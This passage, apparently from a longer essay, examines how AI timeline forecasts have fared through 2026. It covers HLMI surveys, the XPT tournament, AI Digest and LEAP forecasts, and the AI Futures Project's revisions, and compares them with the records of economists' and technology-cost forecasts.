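probability of arrival after m = ½ × probability of no arrival by now

As years pass without HLMI arriving, the right-hand side shrinks, so the median, m, must move later. A forecaster who gives HLMI a 4% chance of arriving each year has a median 17 years away. If HLMI doesn't arrive this year, the median will still be 17 years away next year, so the median date will have moved one year later.

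This predictable drift is compatible with efficient forecasting. The same forecaster gives HLMI a 33.5% chance of arriving within ten years. After one year, there is a 4% chance that it has arrived, and the probability becomes 100%. Otherwise nine years remain, and the probability falls to 30.7%. The average is unchanged:

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 30.7% = 33.5%

An efficient forecaster should therefore expect to move the predicted date slightly later in most years, balanced by a small chance of moving it much earlier. A record that covers only the years before the event leaves out the largest move to an earlier date.

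The drift is slower if the forecaster thought an early arrival unlikely. Suppose researchers in 2016 gave HLMI a 6% chance of arriving by 2022, and their probability of arrival rose by 1.2 percentage points a year around the median date. Once 2022 passed without HLMI, the median should have moved to the date by which they had originally given it a 53% chance of arriving. That date is 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5 years later, or about 2063. On these assumptions, the survey's 2060 was about three years earlier than the passage of time alone would imply, so something had led researchers to expect HLMI sooner even though the headline figure hardly changed.

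### News or slow updating

There are two main explanations for why forecast dates have repeatedly moved earlier. One is news, meaning that AI progressed faster than a reasonable person would have expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and many researchers may have been right to be surprised. The other is underreaction, meaning that researchers were slow to accept evidence of faster progress that they already had. If the past revisions were responses to news, the latest date needs no correction, but if they were late, the next revision will probably move the date earlier again, and readers should already be using an earlier one.

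Three survey rounds are too few to settle this, because they contain only two revisions. Broer and Kohlhas had 196 quarterly observations of the average inflation forecast, and their estimate of 1.12 still had a standard error of 0.29. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so 20 equally informative revisions would give a standard error of about 0.9, and two would give nearly 3. With a standard error that large, no plausible amount of underreaction would be detectable. The regression also requires outcomes, and HLMI has not arrived, so for now researchers can use only Nordhaus's comparison of one revision with the next.

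A run of revisions in the same direction is suggestive but not decisive. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, a forecaster would make three in a row toward earlier dates one time in eight, and five in a row one time in 32. A rational forecaster's date usually moves later, so runs toward earlier dates should be rarer still. But with dozens of people publishing timelines, some would have such a run by chance.

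Sarma and colleagues see a stronger signal in the shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. A quirk in one method is unlikely to explain a shift in all three. The shift is weaker evidence about whether forecasters updated at the right speed, because people using all three methods saw the same new AI systems, and a single surprise could have moved them together.

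By the averaging result above, a survey median can also move earlier several times even if every respondent updates perfectly. If researchers have different private evidence, each will sensibly revise cautiously, and their average will lag behind what they collectively know. How much AI researchers' evidence differs is unknown, so it would be a mistake to apply the SPF's coefficient to their dates.

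Better evidence will come from asking the same people the same question many times, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does. Its organizers will be able to test whether a member who shortened a timeline in one survey tends to shorten it again in the next.

### The AI Futures Project's 2026 revisions

Each of the AI Futures Project's forecasts also comes from the same few people, who explain what changed their minds. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, assuming that development would go as fast as technically feasible. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

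| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They described these timelines as slightly shorter than before. Less than three months later, on November 10, they made a much larger revision. In August Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had given the more demanding "Superhuman AI Researcher" a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors expected it to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The change was especially large for Lifland, whose median date in August for even the Automated Coder was 2030.

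The main cause was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI by itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

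This was startling news by the group's own earlier probabilities. The revision could also be a late correction. If the August model was too slow to allow for such a speed-up, the group had been underreacting to any evidence that pointed to one. It has begun examining why the model was wrong. The group may also have overreacted. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate for the overall pace, and SPF panelists have tended to trust noisy information too much. The group's other calculations mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, which supports a large revision, although several of them use related evidence about how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic.

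Timelines based on growth rates can also shift substantially when the inputs change modestly. One of the group's simpler August methods started from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI made programmers twice as fast, and assumed that the Automated Coder would require a speed-up of 20 times. The quantity that doubles is the speed-up minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. With a doubling time of 5 months, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, shortens this to 15 months and moves the date half a year earlier, to November 2027.

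### What AI forecasters stand to gain

Predicting rapid progress helps leaders of AI companies attract investors and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing results from LEAP, reports that these leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel's experts expected it later. That incentive does not show that the leaders' forecasts are exaggerated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most people with less to gain had underestimated progress.

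Employees of those companies may share their leaders' incentives, but they also see unreleased systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. That gap could come from financial interest, better information, or a tendency for people who expect rapid progress to join these companies.

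This matters for timelines that rely on employees' reports of how much AI helps them. Such reports can be wrong even when nobody is trying to impress anyone. In a 2025 METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the benefit. They argue that the trend is still informative unless the exaggeration has been growing, since people who always overstate by a similar amount will still report an increase when one occurs. That is a reasonable case for using the reports to estimate the growth rate, but not the starting level, which the forecast also needs.

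People who campaign for AI safety benefit from short timelines in another way, because a near date makes their proposals more urgent. The AI Futures Project's November forecast appeared alongside a call for the industry to pause. Campaigners also risk their credibility if the date passes and the forecast hasn't come true. And if governments or companies respond to a warning by slowing down, a forecast that was sound at the time may look like a false alarm. The AI Futures Project made its forecast on the condition that nobody deliberately slows development much, which is important when grading it.

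Skeptics with well-known positions face similar pressures in the opposite direction. Contradicting a fashionable view attracts attention, and abandoning a long timeline after years of defending it is embarrassing. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate about 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant. This gives no reason to think that one camp's commitments distorted its near-term judgment more than the other's.

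Researchers who answer anonymously have little to gain from either a bold forecast or a cautious one. They also have little reason to think hard about the question, and those who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. AI Impacts found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 16% less likely than average to take part in its 2023 survey, and that those who did expected HLMI earlier than other participants. Correcting for their underrepresentation would move the survey's forecast date for HLMI earlier, not later, as critics would expect if worried researchers had been the keenest to respond.

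## How AI forecasts have fared so far

Most of the AI forecasts graded in the past few years were too cautious, but the founders of the field expected progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Someone who studied that record in 1990 would have learned to add decades to any AI timeline, but doing so in the 2020s would have made most forecasts worse.

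### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities participants gave to four AI outcomes that later occurred. Three of these outcomes are scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
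|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43. On this question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

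Across all the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experts' lead on AI did not extend to climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about technology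 as much as knowledge of AI.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them near the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the four AI questions, "no change" would have missed all the progress, so its good overall score is no reason to use it to forecast AI progress. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

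### A survey about 2025

Participants in the AI Digest survey forecast over a shorter horizon and had more recent information. AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast AI in 2025. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They were thus more inclined than most people to expect fast progress.

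| AI benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Best score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

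The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five. The difference was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was off by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have been off by 9. The largest miss was on Cybench, where AI scored 20 points higher than forecast. Epoch AI concluded from some respondents' written reasons that they had neglected the existing trend and had expected companies to avoid publicizing high scores on a test of hacking skills. The RE-Bench result is less certain than the others because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher.

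Forecasts of revenue were much worse. The median forecast put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, and the same multiple of the true figure would have been about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

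Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training in biology. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as always answering 50%.

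They erred in the other direction on public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

### Forecasts made since mid-2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began surveying its members in 2025, and some outcomes have already passed the levels they forecast for later years. Todd, a member, compared several of these forecasts with outcomes in October 2026. In the table, METR's *80% time horizon* is the length of software task that an AI model completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

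| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Group medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
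| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low on some questions. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. Todd graded five forecasts. Three outcomes fell within the stated ranges, and in the other two cases AI progressed much faster than predicted.

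Some of these misses are less dramatic than they look. The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* came from only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment. The new model solved five of them, while each of the best earlier models had solved one. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, so scores can jump without an equally large jump in ability. But Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, so the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was still too low.

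The time-horizon miss was partly due to late data. LEAP began asking the question on April 20, 2026, when the longest published figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, toward the end of the survey period. According to Todd, AI had already passed three hours in April. Many panelists were therefore forecasting December from outdated data. The superforecasters' median on this question was slightly above the experts', so superforecasters do not always expect less from AI.

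Grading forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates easier to find. If a panel predicts a top score of 14% by the end of 2026, one good result can prove it too low at any time, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until the year ends. A tally from October 2026 will therefore contain too many underestimates, even if every verdict is correct. For example, Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it was still open.

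Verdicts on revenue forecasts can also change within months. A two-year scorecard for the essay *Situational Awareness* judged AI revenue to be well below the essay's figure of roughly $100 billion a year. It cited spring 2026 reports of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic, but by July the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion.

A smaller set of forecasts avoids some of these problems because it pairs easy tasks with hard ones. In January 2026 a forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that had about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about five of the ten by December:

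5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

By mid-August AI had clearly done two of them, playing *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It had also proved results worthy of a top mathematics journal, although the forecaster doubted that it could yet write the paper without help. It was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Three or four successes with more than four months left is slightly ahead of schedule. The forecaster judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the total is still compatible with well-calibrated forecasts.

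### The mathematics that nobody expected so soon

The forecast that missed by the most years concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an important open problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

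How surprised the researchers should have been depends on the chance they gave to an early success. If they had thought that success was equally likely in every remaining year that AI had not yet succeeded, their median would imply a 4% chance by September 2026:

1 − 0.5^(1.75 ÷ 29.5) ≈ 0.04

Here 1.75 is the number of years that passed and 29.5 is the number of years to the median. A surprise of that size is troubling but not implausible for a single forecast. This forecast could be graded in 2026 only because the event came early. Any predictions from the same survey that are too optimistic will take much longer to prove wrong.

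LEAP asked its members a similar question between August and September 2025, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. That was a much earlier date than the 2024 survey's, although the question was easier because help from AI was enough. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that panelists who gave high probabilities cited a statement by Google DeepMind about its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, while those who gave low ones ignored or dismissed the statement. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year later, though OpenAI announced the solution rather than Google DeepMind.

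Todd had given a 7% chance of such a success by December 2027, partly from a belief that having original insights would be much harder for AI than answering difficult questions with known answers. Many skeptics of rapid progress made the same assumption, which was wrong in mathematics.

### How far reality lagged behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had the opposite problem. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own programming and then build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace", which is 1 if reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if half as fast. In the scenario, a leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months,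 so by this simple count the pace was about a third.

The group's overall estimate in February 2026 was about 65%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. The scenario expected a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

The overall figure depends heavily on how the group combined its predictions. Averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group preferred the lower range because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it did not want them to dominate the result. The figure for METR's time horizon also depends on the baseline. The same measurements show progress at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of a curve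 that the group had published with an error in it.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as the central figure. Progress had probably sped up, but some of the increase may have come from the group dropping older predictions from its list, including those about scores in mid-2025. The biggest numerical miss was again public attention to AI. In the scenario, the Chinese government had also merged the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign that this had happened.

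The *AI 2027* scenario follows the path its forecasters considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts, so a pace below 1 doesn't mean they expected too much. Lifland's median date for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, while the scenario has one in 2027. The forecasters also grade their own work, so their judgments are probably somewhat generous, though they published the individual predictions and results.

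Kokotajlo's earlier essay about 2026, written in August 2021, has a similar mix of hits and misses. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI assistants that browse the web and run for long periods. He underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026 when, by his own estimate, there were billions. He overestimated AI propaganda, the division of the internet into separate political camps, and how quickly companies could build chip factories.

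### Promises and annual predictions

Leaders of AI companies made some of the few recent forecasts that were too optimistic about AI's abilities. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. By that measure, what they predicted typically happened up to a year late, a much smaller error than predicting 2054 for something that happened in 2026.

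*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks prominent public predictions, gives a harsher tally. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 came true, a prediction of an olympiad gold medal. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by then, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The site deliberately chooses the most publicized predictions, which are more likely than ordinary ones to be extreme, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general.

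The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, offers a longer and less selective record. Its authors graded all 69 year-ahead predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 63% on research, but only 38% on each of geopolitics and investment. Those last two categories had only four predictions each, so the low scores could be bad luck. The authors gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from this record whether they were overconfident.

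Many of the State of AI Report's wrong predictions, like those of the company leaders, were about real developments that came later than predicted. In 2018 the report predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US–China trade conflict within a year. That didn't happen in time, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls.

### Which errors resemble the economists'

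Sorting the forecasts by subject shows that neither "too cautious" nor "too optimistic" describes the whole record.

| Type of question | Usual error | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks | Too low | The AI Digest median was close on most; SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high |
| Mathematical discoveries | Far too low | A few individuals |
| AI company revenue | Too low | *AI 2027* was nearly right for 2025 |
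| Effects on GDP and total employment | Small so far, as most forecasters expected | None among the graded forecasts |
| Public concern, propaganda, chip factories | Too high | Use of chatbots, which grew faster than expected |
| Company leaders' promises | Too early | The olympiad gold medal |

Economists' growth forecasts stay too close to the usual rate before both recessions and booms. Forecasts of AI abilities and revenue likewise stayed too close to an older, slower trend. These errors continued in one direction for several years, so they are closer to those of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which kept expecting productivity growth to return to its earlier pace. The overestimates of public concern look more like the 2023 recession forecasts, which predicted a change that didn't happen.

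Errors on GDP growth and FrontierMath scores are in different units, but one way to compare their size is to measure each against the uncertainty the forecasters stated. If the XPT's probabilities are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, and the distributions were roughly normal, the four AI outcomes were 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations above the center of the superforecasters' distributions. The typical (root mean square) distance was 1.5. For panelists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the same measure was between 1.4 and 2 for forecasts one to two years ahead. So the superforecasters' errors on AI were large, but relative to stated uncertainty they were about the size of the errors economists have made for decades.

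The experts' typical distance was only 0.9, no larger than they should have expected. This is more favorable than the headline about underestimated progress suggests, but it makes individual experts look better than they were, because their disagreement widens the group's average distribution. The results also all fell on the same side of the center, and wider ranges alone would not correct that.

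Some of the causes of error also affect economic forecasts. Both kinds of forecaster have relied on old data, such as the stale revenue figure in the AI Digest survey and the early GDP figures of 2008, and have had to guess whether a recent change would last. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier rate, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Such a forecast can be sensible even though it will almost certainly miss, as can a growth forecast that averages a recession and an expansion.

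AI benchmarks add a difficulty that GDP forecasters rarely face. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, so equal progress can produce very unequal gains in points. Todd admits to having overlooked this at first. It helps to work with odds:

odds = share solved ÷ share not solved

On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a 34-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer. Another 34-fold increase would bring the score to 96% by the end of 2026, close to the 94% that AI reached in September. But OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% in December 2024. Measured from that score, the odds only doubled in 2025, and another doubling would bring the score to only 60%. Even simple extrapolation therefore requires judgment when progress comes in jumps, because the choice of starting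 score changes this forecast by 36 points.

### One acceleration behind many misses

The same faster trend after 2024 raised most of the outcomes that forecasters were graded on, so their errors on mathematics, programming, cybersecurity and revenue are not independent. A model that reasons better will usually score higher on several benchmarks, and companies can then sell it to more customers. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are closely correlated with those on the survey's other three benchmarks.

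When errors are correlated, a formula shows how many independent questions would provide the same information about a forecaster's average error:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

n is the number of questions, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two of them. If ρ is 0.5, 20 questions provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and 200 provide as much as just under 2. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has estimated ρ for AI forecasts. But unless ρ is very small, we learn little about whether AI forecasters are cautious in general by adding more benchmarks from the same two years.

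The shared cause also complicates any ranking of forecasters. Someone who always expects rapid progress would have done well since 2024 without any insight into when progress speeds up, but badly in the decades after Simon's prediction. The graded probability forecasts start in 2022 and cover one acceleration and no long slowdown, so they don't yet show which forecasters recognized the change and which would have predicted it in any year.

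## Which lessons carry over to AI timelines and risk estimates

The economists' record supports an argument for distrusting AI forecasts, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Economists have long data series, developed theories, regular practice and quick feedback.
2. Even so, they miss breaks in trend and overstate their precision.
3. AI forecasters have less data, theory, practice and feedback.
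4. So AI forecasts deserve less trust than economic ones.

Economists do have these advantages, but they get little practice at forecasting recessions, the events that matter most. The United States had only seven between 1969 and the pandemic, so an economist might forecast four or five in a career. Economists are overconfident mainly in forecasts more than a year ahead, but most AI timelines extend at least that far, so economists' better calibration over shorter periods gives little reason to trust those timelines.

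AI forecasters have less evidence to learn from than macroeconomic forecasters when they predict the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Nobody has had feedback on such a date, and the researchers who answer surveys don't forecast for a living. Superforecasters have practice, but on questions that resolve within about two years, according to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. People who forecast next year's benchmark scores get feedback sooner, because companies publish results within months. The AI Digest survey's median forecasts for 2025 were more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, while the recession probabilities from the Survey of Professional Forecasters contained no useful information a year ahead.

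The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that AI progress is at least as hard to predict as the economy. Training and data help only if the subject is predictable. A tide table gives the time of high water on any day next year, but a trader with far more data can't reliably predict whether a share price will rise tomorrow.

The premise that forecasting AI progress is like forecasting recessions is the easiest to attack. Many recessions come from shocks, and policy can prevent some of the ones forecasters predict. AI progress depends on measurable inputs such as chips, spending and research effort. AI also rarely loses an ability it has gained, whereas an economy can shrink. On this view, the record of forecasts about other technologies is a fairer comparison than the record on recessions.

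### Forecasting technologies from their trends

The most useful test of such forecasts is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year in each record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the preceding few years of data, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

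Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and is negative when costs are falling. The noise doesn't fade. If a shortage makes a product 10% more expensive this year, the model expects it to stay 10% above its old path. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster measures the average change over the last m years and assumes that it will continue. If K is the typical size of the yearly noise, then

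expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from estimating the drift with limited data, since an error in the yearly pace grows in proportion to the number of years. The table gives the square root of the bracket, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's noise.

| Years ahead | Pace estimated from 5 years of data | From 20 years | Pace known exactly |
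|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 |

The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the length of the data, a wrong estimate of the pace is likely to cause more error than future shocks. Anyone who relies on the faster AI trend since 2024 has two or three years of data, so the accuracy of their 2030 forecast already depends mostly on whether they measured the pace correctly. Adding older data would lengthen the record but mix in a slower trend.

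Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version of the model that allows for these runs fitted well. Farmer and Lafond found breaks in the trends, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. Forecasts were more accurate when they used more data, up to 16 years, which suggests that each technology's pace was fairly stable. More than 11 years ahead, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast.

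Their forecast for solar panels shows how a strong trend differs from GDP growth. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The method gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, and the same formula gives about a 26% chance that they would cost more after one year. Growth forecasts become less useful at longer horizons, but a forecaster with a well-measured trend becomes more certain of the direction of change. The size of the change is still uncertain, and the formula's 95% range for 2030 runs from about $0.02 to $1.10 per watt.

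Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. Across the 53 technologies, the year-to-year noise was roughly three-quarters of the average yearly improvement. Suppose a forecaster has ten years of data on a technology that is this noisy and halves in cost about every 17 months. If the trend reaches a given cost ten years from now, the typical error in that date is about five years in either direction. If it reaches that cost in two years, the typical error is about a year and a half. Even if the underlying trend continues, the forecaster can therefore give only a wide range of dates.

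These results make trend forecasts look somewhat better than they are. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies after looking at their full records, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known to leave it out. Long cost records also exist mainly for products that reached the market, so technologies that stalled early are missing. But poor measurement of some products probably made the forecasts look worse than they were.

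Experts did no better on nuclear power, whose cost in the United States they underestimated by a factor of about three for several decades. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), even the median of all participants' forecasts showed no sign of being more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. AI forecasters therefore need a good reason to depart from a trend.

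Agreement between two trend methods adds less support than it seems to. Wright's law predicts costs from total units produced, while the generalized Moore's law used above predicts them from the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. AI timelines based on computing power and those based on benchmark scores could likewise both be wrong for the same reason.

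### What a trend leaves out

Forecasters can use a trend to predict when AI will score 90% on a test, but not to determine which score amounts to human-level ability. Farmer and Lafond faced a milder version of this problem. They could follow the price of a television, but televisions had improved so much that the price no longer referred to the same product. They forecast cost partly because it can be compared across technologies. There is no comparable unit for measuring whether AI is better than human workers at every task.

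The XPT's superforecasters gave very different answers depending on how the question defined the milestone, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*:

| Milestone | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" exists | 50% by 2060 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.75% by 2070 |

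These are all reasonable definitions of very powerful AI, but depending on which one they chose, someone could quote the same people as thinking it more likely than not to arrive by 2070, or very unlikely to.

Measurable inputs can also be hard to forecast. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model that estimates how much computation training transformative AI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and projects when a developer could afford it. Cotra's median date was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. When the tournament's organizers kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required but used superforecasters' predictions of chip prices, spending and software efficiency, the median moved to about 2090. The cost of computing soon fell outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

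With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model implied a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, about nine times the 3.75% they gave when asked directly. Part of this gap may exist because the direct question's definition required explosive economic growth. But the gap also suggests that the superforecasters doubted that enough computation would lead to transformative AI.

AI's economic effects could also lag behind its abilities. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, explained one reason in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin. An AI trained in a data center might resemble a brilliant new graduate who learns very well but has no experience of a particular company or a full business cycle. Running more copies can't give it experience of events that haven't happened yet. Ord put the delay between extraordinary intelligence and senior-level performance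 at six months to 20 years, depending on the job. That range is his personal judgment, but one so wide would far exceed the error in many trend forecasts.

Technology forecasts are a better comparison than economic forecasts for predictions of computing costs, and of benchmark scores over a few years. They show that some aspects of AI are predictable. The economists' record is more relevant to predictions of when AI will match people at everything or raise economic growth, because these also rely on untested judgments about thresholds, adoption and policy.

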